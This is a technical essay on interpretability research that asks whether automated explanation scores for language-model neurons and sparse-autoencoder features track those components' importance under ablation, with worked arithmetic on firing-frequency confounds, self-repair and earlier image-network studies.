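# Do interpretability scores measure meaning, or only how important a component is?

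## How legibility and importance are measured

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a neural network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Much of this work consists of writing short descriptions of parts of a network. Large language models have too many parts for people to describe by hand, so researchers have a second language model write the descriptions. They grade each description by how well it predicts when the part it describes is active.

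Such a grade measures legibility, which is how well a short description captures when the part fires. Importance is how much the model's output changes when someone removes or alters the part. The two might correlate because networks compute with parts that people can describe. They might also correlate or diverge because both depend on how often and how strongly the part fires and on which texts the researchers searched.

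*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a simple case, in which one part of the network, a "feature" (explained below), detects apostrophes. A high score for the label "apostrophes" would mean that a reader could predict from the label alone where the feature fires in new text. Removing the feature mainly lowers the logit (the raw number behind a candidate token's probability) of "s", which follows the apostrophe in possessives and in "let's". The label doesn't mention this effect but is reasonably consistent with it.

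*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Activating the feature makes the model produce words related to reputation. But no simple description of the input predicts when it fires, and it scored 0.6 on a test where random guessing scores about 0.5.

### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

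A neuron has one numerical value, its activation, at every token, which makes it the obvious part of a network to label. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so no single label fits them. One neuron in a small language model fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and one in an image network responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than a layer has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, nearly at right angles to the others. Any single neuron then contributes to many directions.

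A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to recover those directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied one to a tiny language model at the AI company Anthropic, and Anthropic's summary of the work gives the yield: more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. Their encoder takes the vector x of a layer's activations at one token and computes an activation for each feature i:

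fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

ReLU turns negative values into zero, and training sets the weights wᵢ and the offset bᵢ. The decoder rebuilds the original activations as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, the vector it adds when it fires. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty, λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖. The penalty grows with the total activation, which pushes most features to zero on most tokens. A common alternative, the TopK SAE, keeps only the k largest activations; Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used k = 64. The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The SAEs for that model explained at least 65% of the variance of its activations, so up to 35% could lie outside any feature.

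A feature therefore has an input side, the activation fᵢ(x), and an output side, the direction dᵢ and what later layers do with it. Labels usually describe only the input side, while importance depends on both. Here, *component* means any part that researchers label or remove, such as a neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) or an SAE feature.

### Writing an explanation and scoring it

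The standard procedure goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. The team ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 texts, picked the 20 that activated a given neuron most, and showed GPT-4 those texts with their activations (Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability*, 2024). GPT-4 returned a short explanation. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, received only the explanation and predicted the neuron's activations on text. The team then compared the predicted activations with the real ones.

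Paulo and colleagues adapted the procedure to SAE features. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they then gave an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 excerpts on which the feature fired, each 32 tokens long with the activating tokens marked. EleutherAI, the research group where the work began, gives an example with three excerpts whose marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". A good explainer should answer with something like "idioms". The last step is to test that answer on other passages, and three tests are in common use.

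Simulation scoring is the original method. The simulator predicts how strongly the component fires at each token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true activations, and 0 means no linear relation. Because most components are inactive on most text, a random sample may contain little activity to predict, so researchers often mix top-activating passages with random ones. OpenAI reported that most explanations of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons scored poorly, that just over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting".

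In detection scoring, a language model reads the explanation and a mixed batch of whole passages, then tries to pick out the passages on which the feature fires, without predicting how strongly. EleutherAI's version uses five passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range and twenty random passages on which it doesn't fire. The score is the share of correct answers, weighted so that the two groups count equally.

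Fuzzing works at the level of tokens. Every passage contains real activity, but in some, the experimenters mark the wrong tokens, and the scoring model must identify which passages are marked correctly. Fuzzing and detection catch different faults. An explanation that names the right words but misses the required context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially when the words are common.

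EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" is too broad because it covers every case where the feature fires, but also many where it doesn't. The label "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow. It produces no false positives, but it misses "stop" after "won't". Randomly chosen passages where the feature doesn't fire rarely contain "stop", so testing on them seldom shows that the first label is too broad.

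In work by Paulo and colleagues, the label "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. A label for a first-layer feature, which amounts to "nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts", scored 0.68 and 0.56. When people rated 81 explanations against the passages, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. The scores therefore agree loosely with human judgements of how well an explanation fits. A later section discusses doubts about what else can produce a high score.

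Bills and colleagues also devised a score that involves the model's output. It measures how far the output distribution moves when the simulator's predictions replace a neuron's activations, then divides by how far it moves when the neuron's mean activation replaces them instead. The score is one minus that ratio. Atkinson and Feucht note that the team mostly used plain correlation because this test required a lot of compute. The score does not measure importance, because the division cancels the size of the neuron's effect, so a trivial neuron and a crucial one can both score 0.9.

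### Removing a component

Ablation measures importance directly. Delisle and Tan set fⱼ to zero in the SAE's reconstruction and define the importance of feature j as the resulting rise in cross-entropy, the average negative log probability the model assigns to the actual next token. They measure this rise relative to the model running on the full reconstruction. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, explain that this should be the baseline because a comparison with the original activations would also count the SAE's reconstruction error, which has nothing to do with feature j. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, instead leave the error in place and subtract only the feature's contribution from the original activations.

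The importance score also depends on the value that replaces the activation. Zero-ablation removes the whole contribution fⱼ(x)dⱼ. Mean-ablation sets the activation to a fixed reference value r, usually an average, which changes the layer by (r − fⱼ(x))dⱼ. A feature that fires at nearly the same level on every token can look vital under zero-ablation and irrelevant under mean-ablation.

Guo and colleagues give an example in which ranking features by their activations gives a different picture from removing them. Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. The features were ranked by how their activations vary with the model's answer. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, although it altered the layer's activations four times as much as removing the 23rd. Removing the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that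 feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer. Guo and colleagues picked this case after the fact as an illustration, and the ranking is not an explanation score, but the case shows that a large change to a layer's activations does not always have a large effect on the model's output.

Ablation needs a separate run of the model for every feature. Attribution estimates many effects at once from a gradient, which records how fast an output F would change with each small change in the activations. For a stated edit Δ, Guo and colleagues define it as

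α(Δ) = E[Δ · ∇F],

the edit multiplied by the gradient and averaged over prompts. For zero-ablation at a single token the product becomes −fⱼ(x)(dⱼ · ∇F), in which the feature's activation is itself a factor. The estimate treats the model's response as a straight line, so it can fail for large edits. In practice it does fairly well: Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between attribution and ablation effects in their case studies, and Guo and colleagues found that attribution gave the right sign for 91–97% of single-feature ablations that had any effect.

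A feature's importance depends on the prompts and output used to measure it. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features whose ablation most changed the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" related to Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When they asked instead for his team's biggest rival, the Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, but the California feature had little effect.

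Removing a single feature can also fail to reveal its role. In preliminary checks for *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, ablating one feature rarely changed the behaviour that researchers already knew was tied to it. A large ablation effect is therefore stronger evidence that a feature matters than a small effect is that it doesn't.

### Three claims about scores and importance

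Discussions of legible and important components often run together three claims that need different evidence.

Claim (a) is that explanation scores rise with importance. Testing it requires scoring and ablating the same random sample of components on comparable text. A clear positive correlation would support the claim, and no correlation or a negative one would count against it.

Some results favour (a). *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports that removing features with a clear semantic role moved the logit of their main token by 0.8 to 7.1, against 0.02 to 0.12 for neighbouring features of matched size. The gap is large, but it was measured on the token each semantic feature promotes, which the neighbouring feature would not be expected to affect much. By contrast, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, compared hundreds of SAEs and found that the most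 dominant features, those with the largest average share of total activation, were systematically less interpretable. This counts against (a) only to the extent that more dominant features also cause more damage when ablated.

Claim (b) is that scores and importance both depend on activation statistics, above all on how often and how strongly a component fires. This shared dependence can make the correlation between them positive or negative. For example, if features that fire on nearly every token carry much of the computation and are hard to describe briefly, scores would fall as importance rises across the whole SAE, even if the more legible feature mattered more in any pair that fired equally often. Comparing components with similar firing frequency and strength tests the claim. If the relation between score and importance weakens or reverses within such groups, (b) gains support. If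 the relation does not change, these statistics do not explain it.

Part of (b) already has strong evidence. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.896 between activation size alone and the change in the model's output distribution, across 303 ablations of SAE features in Pythia-410M, a small research model. But in the Sacramento example, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, and the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity. The results need not conflict, because a strongly active feature can change the output distribution as a whole without changing the relative probability of two particular cities. Templeton and colleagues also call their example somewhat cherry-picked.

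Activation size does not fully explain the effect of removing a feature either. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared features tied to a single token, which are among the easiest features to describe, with random features of similar average activation. Removing the single-token features lowered the target token's logit more than removing the random ones, even in the quarter with the weakest activations.

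Claim (c) is that researchers score only some components, so a pattern among published labels may not hold for the rest. If a feature never fires in the searched text, the explainer has no examples from which to label it. In one Gemma SAE with 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% never fired in their 10 million tokens and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, these figures fell to 1% and 15%, so many of the features that never fired in the first corpus do fire on other text. Researchers also choose which features to present. Templeton and colleagues state that they selected their four showcase features for their straightforward interpretations, and they assessed randomly drawn features separately. To test (c), researchers could label and ablate the omitted components on text that activates them. Finding a different relation between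 score and importance would support (c). If the relation were the same, the omissions would have reduced coverage without distorting the result.

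## How firing frequency and activation size enter both measurements

Zero-ablating a feature on a token where it is inactive doesn't change the output. The average effect over a large text therefore includes mostly zeros for a rare feature and fewer for a common one, regardless of what either feature does when it fires. Explanation scores also depend on how often a feature fires, because a label has few chances to be wrong about a rare feature. The size of both effects can be derived with a little algebra, and for several common scores the two effects are opposite.

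### Average importance

The starting point is the straight-line estimate behind attribution, which *AtP* (2024) derives as a first-order Taylor expansion. Write f(x) for a feature's activation at token x, and s(x) for its sensitivity, the rise in the model's loss per unit of activation removed. To first order, zero-ablation at x costs f(x)s(x). Let p be the firing frequency, the share of tokens on which the feature fires. On all other tokens the product is zero, so the average cost is

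E[f(x)s(x)] = p × E[f(x)s(x) | f(x) > 0],

the firing frequency times the average of activation × sensitivity over the tokens where the feature fires.

In an invented example, feature A fires on 10% of tokens with an activation of 2, and each unit of activation lowers the loss by 0.01. Feature B fires on 0.1% of tokens with an activation of 10, and each unit lowers the loss by 0.05. Removing A raises the loss by 0.02 wherever it fires, or 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 per token on average. Removing B raises the loss by 0.5 wherever it fires, but only 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 per token on average. A is therefore four times as important as B on average, but B is 25 times as important where it fires. An engineer deciding which features to drop from a model would want the average, while someone trying to explain one strange answer would want the increase in loss at that answer.

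Some definitions of importance include firing frequency and activation size. *Follow the Features* (2026), which uses SAE features to reduce the data needed for instruction-tuning, defines importance as a feature's mean activation over the dataset times the length of its decoder vector, divided by a measure of how much its activations vary when it fires. Mean activation is p times the typical activation when active. With the other terms equal, A would get 0.2 and B 0.01, a ratio of 20. The formula has no term for the model's output. It may suit the choice of training data, but if someone used it and found that important features fire often, that result would follow from the definition.

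Firing frequencies vary widely in real SAEs. Zhang and Wang report that typically only 0.02–0.04% of an SAE's features fire on more than 90% of inputs, but in one SAE for a Pythia model the share was 10.18%. Size can vary with frequency. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, measured the length of the vector that ablation removes in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The median was 3.60 in the rarest tenth of features and 14.76 in the most frequent tenth. Unlike in the invented pair, the more frequent features were also stronger, so both factors raised their average importance.

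Correcting for activation size can reverse a comparison between features. Noël used KL divergence to measure how far the model's output distribution moved when a feature was removed. The rarest tenth of a trained SAE's features had about 0.68 times the effect of features with matching firing frequency from a random, untrained SAE. Dividing the effect by the length of the removed vector raised that ratio to about 1.69. Both differences were statistically significant, though the groups had only 40 and 35 features. Once the analysis took size into account, firing frequency no longer predicted the effect in either SAE.

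KL divergence is zero when nothing changes and is never negative, so it has no first-order term, and for small edits it grows with the square of the edit. Dividing once by the vector's length may therefore not remove all of the influence of size. If the measure grows with the square of the effect, B also now ranks above A, because A's average is 0.1 × 0.02² = 0.00004 and B's is 0.001 × 0.5² = 0.00025, about six times as large. Two teams could ablate the same features on the same text and rank them in opposite orders because one recorded loss and the other KL divergence.

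The straight-line estimate is also least reliable for strong activations. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) analyses its error, whose largest term normally grows with the square of the edit. With equal curvature and decoder length, that term would be 25 times larger for B than for A. The paper adds a second-order correction, and its bound on the remaining error held for 82% of the component–prompt pairs tested in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma 2 2B. For SAE features, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) found the simple estimate generally good but sometimes too low. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient over steps between the original and the edited activation, improved the estimate significantly.

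### The same arithmetic for explanation scores

When a label predicts only whether a feature fires at each token, its accuracy depends on how often the feature fires. If the feature fires on a fraction p of tokens and the label correctly predicts half of those firings with no false positives, the label is wrong on p/2 of all tokens, so its accuracy is 1 − p/2. That is 0.95 for A and 0.9995 for B, although the two labels are equally incomplete. A label that predicted B would never fire would still score 0.999.

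Now suppose the label is too broad and covers every firing plus an equal number of silent tokens. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of firings and the share of silent tokens that the label gets right, is 1 − p/(2(1 − p)), or about 0.944 for A and 0.9995 for B. Precision, the share of predicted firings that are real, is 0.5 for both.

| Score | Label covers half the firings (A / B) | Label covers twice too many tokens (A / B) |
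|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 / 0.9995 | 0.90 / 0.999 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.944 / 0.9995 |
| Precision | 1 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Recall (share of firings covered) | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 / 1 |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.67 / 0.67 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.71 |

Accuracy gives the rare feature a higher score whether the label is too narrow or too broad, while balanced accuracy does so only when the label is too broad. EleutherAI's detection score is a balanced accuracy, so it has the same weakness, but in a milder form because it counts whole passages, which are more likely than single tokens to contain a firing.

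Suppose every label in an SAE covers half of its feature's firings, and every feature has the same effect whenever it fires. Rarer features would then have higher accuracy and lower average importance. A researcher would find a perfect negative correlation between legibility and importance, caused entirely by differences in firing frequency. With F1 in place of accuracy, there would be no correlation. This is the mechanism behind claim (b), and it makes a correlation between scores and importance hard to interpret without knowing the formula for each.

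### Testing the scores with missing and extra labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) checked 18 scores for faults of this kind. It begins with an imaginary neuron that fires only on pets, tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall gives the label "animal" a perfect 1 because the label covers every image on which the neuron fires. Precision gives "dog" a perfect 1 because the neuron fires on every dog. Only "pet" gets a perfect score from intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of images where the label applies and the neuron fires by the number where at least one of these is true.

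Oikarinen and colleagues' two tests start from correct yes-or-no labels for a concept. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the "yes" labels, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random "yes" labels until there are twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. The researchers counted how often each score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and passed it if it did so more than 90% of the time. They ran the tests on real units from vision and language models in eight settings, and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly and fire on 0.01% to 49.9% of inputs.

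Five scores passed both tests: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Extra labels never changed recall, and missing labels did not change precision in the simulations. Most of the other failures occurred because the neurons rarely fire. Accuracy and balanced accuracy passed both tests on simulated neurons that fire on at least 1% of inputs. At 0.1%, deleting half the labels lowers accuracy by 0.0005, and doubling them lowers balanced accuracy by the same amount, which is below the passing threshold of 0.001. That threshold is arbitrary, but a smaller one would only move the failure to rarer neurons, because these drops shrink towards zero as neurons fire less often. F1 drops by a third at every frequency.

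The most important result for language models concerns sampling. Bills and colleagues calculated their correlations on a mixture of top-activating and random text. To imitate this, Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random. Correlation passes the extra-labels test on a uniform sample but failed it on this mixture. It detected the extra labels in 92.8% of simulations for neurons that fire on 10% of inputs, 22.6% for those that fire on 1%, and 2.7% for those that fire on 0.1%. When a label is too broad, its false predictions lie among ordinary inputs, and 25 random draws seldom include one if the neuron fires rarely. For a neuron with firing frequency p, the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − (1 − p)²⁵, which gives 93%, 22% and 2.5%, almost exactly the rates in the simulations. A high correlation on such a mixture is therefore weak evidence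 that the label for a rare feature is narrow enough.

Random extra labels only crudely imitate the mistakes in real explanations. When Oikarinen and colleagues instead used real broader categories for ImageNet classes, correlation with top-and-random sampling detected the change for 70% of neurons, compared with 47% for random additions, but still failed the test. Passing is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passed both tests, yet adding 1 to all of a neuron's activations ruined the score's ability to pick out the right concept, even though the next layer's bias could absorb such a constant. On units with known concepts, Pearson correlation on a uniform sample was the best of all the scores at ranking correct explanations above wrong ones. Most of those units were in the final layer, however, and hidden units may behave differently.

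### What ablation puts in a component's place

Measuring importance has problems beyond averaging. An ablated component still has some value, and that value can itself do harm. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, in which the model loses information the component carried, from spoofing, in which the replacement supplies false information. A spoofed model may treat the prompt as a different one, or combine activations in a way that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion measures what the component contributed.

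Besides setting a component to zero or its mean, researchers replace its value with the one it takes on another input chosen at random (resample ablation) or on a matched prompt with the relevant detail changed (counterfactual ablation). Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage on average, found by gradient descent. If a replacement is drawn at random, without regard to the prompt, its expected damage is the average over the constants that might be drawn, which can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. Any damage beyond that of the best constant must therefore come from spoofing.

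They tested the methods on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median attention head or MLP block (the other main type of layer in these models), optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero-ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean-ablation. So most of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from inserting the zero, not from losing the component. The methods also ranked components differently. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.59 for zero-ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

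These figures may not carry over to SAE features. Zero is an unusual output for an attention head but the most common value of a sparse feature, so zeroing a feature probably does less spoofing. Mean-ablation is the more unusual edit here, because it slightly activates the feature wherever it was inactive. A's mean activation is 0.2. If its sensitivity were 0.01 on every token, mean-ablation would lose 0.1 × 1.8 × 0.01 = 0.0018 on tokens where A fires and gain 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0018 on tokens where it doesn't. The average effect would be zero, compared with 0.002 under zero-ablation. In general, the average first-order effect of mean-ablation is the covariance of activation and sensitivity, so it depends on whether the feature fires where it is useful.

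Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to compare replacement values. They study how four language models judge statements true or false, using pairs of prompts that differ in only one fact. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, its neutral value is the midpoint, 2. Setting it to zero on the true statement removes the evidence for "true" and also pushes the neuron past its value for the false statement. On the false statement, the same zero strengthens the correct answer. Mean-ablation is roughly neutral on average, but when a pair's two activations are close together, even a small distance from the midpoint is a strong intervention. The strength of any one method therefore depends on the data and varies from prompt to prompt.

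### Self-repair

Ablation can make a component look less important than it is, even with a well-chosen replacement, because later layers often compensate for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the direct and total effects of layers in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer while everything else stays fixed, and its total effect is the change in that logit when the layer is ablated. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since ablation can also disrupt later layers. After one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP layers that normally reduce the preferred answer's logit reduced it less. In the middle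 layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers may compensate more fully for the loss of more important components.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same behaviour for single attention heads on general training text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3. The amount restored varied greatly from token to token, and removing the head sometimes improved the prediction. Part of the repair comes from rescaling. The model divides its final activations by their overall size before producing an output. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so the remaining contributions are scaled up even if no other head or neuron responds. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair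 to this rescaling. The effect should be strongest for components with large outputs, which is another way activation size can affect measured importance.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues propose that some later components already oppose the ablated component before ablation, and that ablation removes the signal that triggers this opposition. They varied the main neurons' signal in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) to the value for the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured each later component's contribution to the verdict. Each contribution followed a straight line, own + γλ, where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the main neurons. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights, with a negative slope. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less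 than Rushing and Nanda estimated, but they removed heads on general text, whereas Ahmad and colleagues swapped activations in one true-or-false task.

If the counterweight account is right, ablation correctly measures a net effect, but that effect can be small because a large contribution and a large opposing one mostly cancel. It is unclear how this would change a correlation with legibility. Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights promote or suppress readable words for truth and falsity, so their ratio of counterweights may not hold for components that are hard to describe.

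### Averages that hide opposite effects

Effects on individual inputs can also cancel out in an average. If removing B raised the loss by 0.5 on half of its firings and lowered it by 0.5 on the other half, B's average importance would be zero. Averaging the absolute values avoids this but doesn't show whether the feature helps or harms.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes two real cases. In the first, an SAE feature seemed important for the Mary-and-John task when the researchers averaged over all prompts, but it took part only in those where the repeated name comes first. In the second, they added a vector to a model's activations to steer its answers about gun rights. The average response rose smoothly as they increased the vector's strength, but the steering had the opposite effect on a significant fraction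 of the prompts. The researchers recommend reporting the variance next to the mean, and warn that searching for the subset that explains the variance can turn into p-hacking, which means testing hypotheses until one happens to fit.

Such variation appears to be large in Noël's data. Noël analysed 200 features in six related SAEs, using up to six tokens for each feature in each SAE. The choice of token accounted for 67.4% of the variance in ablation effects, and the identity of the feature for 16.9%. Activation size, its rank and the token's position in the text together explained only 0.5% of the variation between tokens. Activation size may explain so little here, despite its correlation of 0.896 with output change in Pythia-410M, because Noël measured each feature only at its strongest tokens. A feature's activations presumably differ little across those tokens, so most of the remaining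 variation would come from sensitivity.

Many studies avoid averaging by ablating a feature only at the token where it activates most strongly. This measures something close to B's 0.5, not its 0.0005, and it makes the result depend on which SAE is used to choose the token. Noël matched similar features between six SAEs that Google had released for the same layer of one model. The matched features peaked at the same token in only 30% to 48% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs. Averaging over more tokens does not guarantee a stable ranking either. In most of the models that Delisle and Tan tested, the 50 most important features were unstable whether importance was measured by zero-ablation, mean-ablation or gradients.

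## Labelled neurons and ablation damage in image networks

Researchers first compared legibility with importance in image classifiers, years before anyone trained an SAE on a large language model. These networks sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "bedroom" or "ski resort". Researchers could therefore measure an ablation's damage to each class separately, and their conclusions depended heavily on whether they averaged over the classes. Most of the networks are convolutional, meaning that each unit applies one small filter at every position in the image, so its activation is a map, not a single number.

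### Class selectivity and matching concepts

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, borrowed a measure from neuroscience. They averaged each unit's activation over the images in each class and calculated a class selectivity index:

selectivity = (μₘₐₓ − μ₋ₘₐₓ) / (μₘₐₓ + μ₋ₘₐₓ)

Here μₘₐₓ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ₋ₘₐₓ is its mean activation on the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on bedrooms and 1 on the other classes scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the unit responds equally to every class, and 1 means it responds to only one.

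The selectivity index is a poor measure of a unit's legibility. Suppose a network has ten classes, five of them animals, and a unit responds equally to every animal and to nothing else. The word "animal" describes the unit perfectly, but its selectivity is only 0.38. The index also ignores the size of the responses, so a unit that averages 0.003 on one class and 0.001 elsewhere scores 0.5, the same as a unit that averages 3 and 1.

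*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to labelling. The team assembled images with pixel-by-pixel annotations of objects, parts, materials and colours, plus whole-image labels for scenes and textures. For each unit, they found the activation level exceeded at only 0.5% of positions and marked the regions above that level. They then computed the intersection over union (IoU) of those regions with each annotated concept, using areas instead of numbers of images. They labelled the unit with the best-matching concept and counted it as a detector if the IoU exceeded 0.04.

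A unit can score well only if its concept is in the annotations. Among units that people could interpret in AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters found 71% of the automatic labels descriptive in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, where the annotations included too few colours and textures.

Bau and colleagues also replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random perpendicular mixtures of them. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. But if the next layer reverses the mixing, the network's outputs stay the same, so a layer can lose most of its labels without changing what the network does.

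### Average damage and the worst-hit class

Morcos and colleagues zeroed units one at a time in three networks and measured how much the loss on test images changed. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, meaning that more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relation. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. The team warned that studying highly selective units may be misleading, but noted that they had tested selectivity only for classes, not for other features.

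Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that most of the damage from removing a unit doesn't show up in overall accuracy. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

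Part of this pattern follows from the definition of selectivity, for the same reason that rarely firing features tend to have small average effects. A unit with a selectivity of 1 is active for only one class, so zeroing it only affects images of that class. With 365 equally common classes, this can lower overall accuracy by at most 1/365, or 0.27 percentage points, a limit that doesn't apply to unselective units.

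In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) defined selective units as those that respond to a small fraction of images. Deleting unselective units significantly reduced performance, while deleting a selective unit slightly improved it. Low firing frequency can explain why deleting a selective unit had a small effect, but not why it improved performance. Networks with both kinds of unit still performed best.

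Zhou and colleagues found that ablating a more selective unit in AlexNet reduced overall accuracy less but reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) gives the correlation between selectivity and the change in accuracy on the worst-hit class as about −0.22, which is negative because a loss of accuracy counts as a negative change. Selectivity therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that change, and many highly selective units were unimportant even by this measure.

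The damage to the worst-hit class is the largest of 365 noisy estimates, so removing even a unit with no special role would appear to damage some class. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by also removing random mixtures of units, like those in *Network Dissection*. Removing real units did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing mixtures. Mixing the units therefore weakens both their match with concepts and their importance to particular classes. Dropout, a training method that silences random units at each step, had the same two effects when the team applied it to AlexNet's last convolutional layer. But both comparisons are between whole layers, so neither shows that the better-labelled units within a layer matter more.

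In AlexNet, concept matches were a fair guide to which class ablation would damage most, but a weak guide to the size of the damage. A simple classifier was trained on units from three copies of the network and tested on units from two others. Using a unit's overlap with each concept, it identified the worst-hit class for 38.67% of units, compared with 0.27% for a uniform guess among 365 classes. Using the unit's selectivity for each class instead worked almost as well, at 38.08%.

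### Removing many units at once

If several units carry the same information, removing any one of them may do little harm. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed units in sequence, each time choosing the one whose loss most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered that accuracy by 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random units barely changed it. Because they chose units by the damage caused, the experiment shows that a class can depend on a few units, but it doesn't show that those units are the selective ones.

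Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, studied fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. They chose neurons without looking at damage, ranking them by mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about the class, and by a version of class selectivity. When they ranked the whole network together by mutual information, removing the lowest-ranked neurons did more harm than removing random ones, much as Morcos and colleagues had found. When they ranked neurons within single layers instead, removing the highest-ranked ones generally did the most harm.

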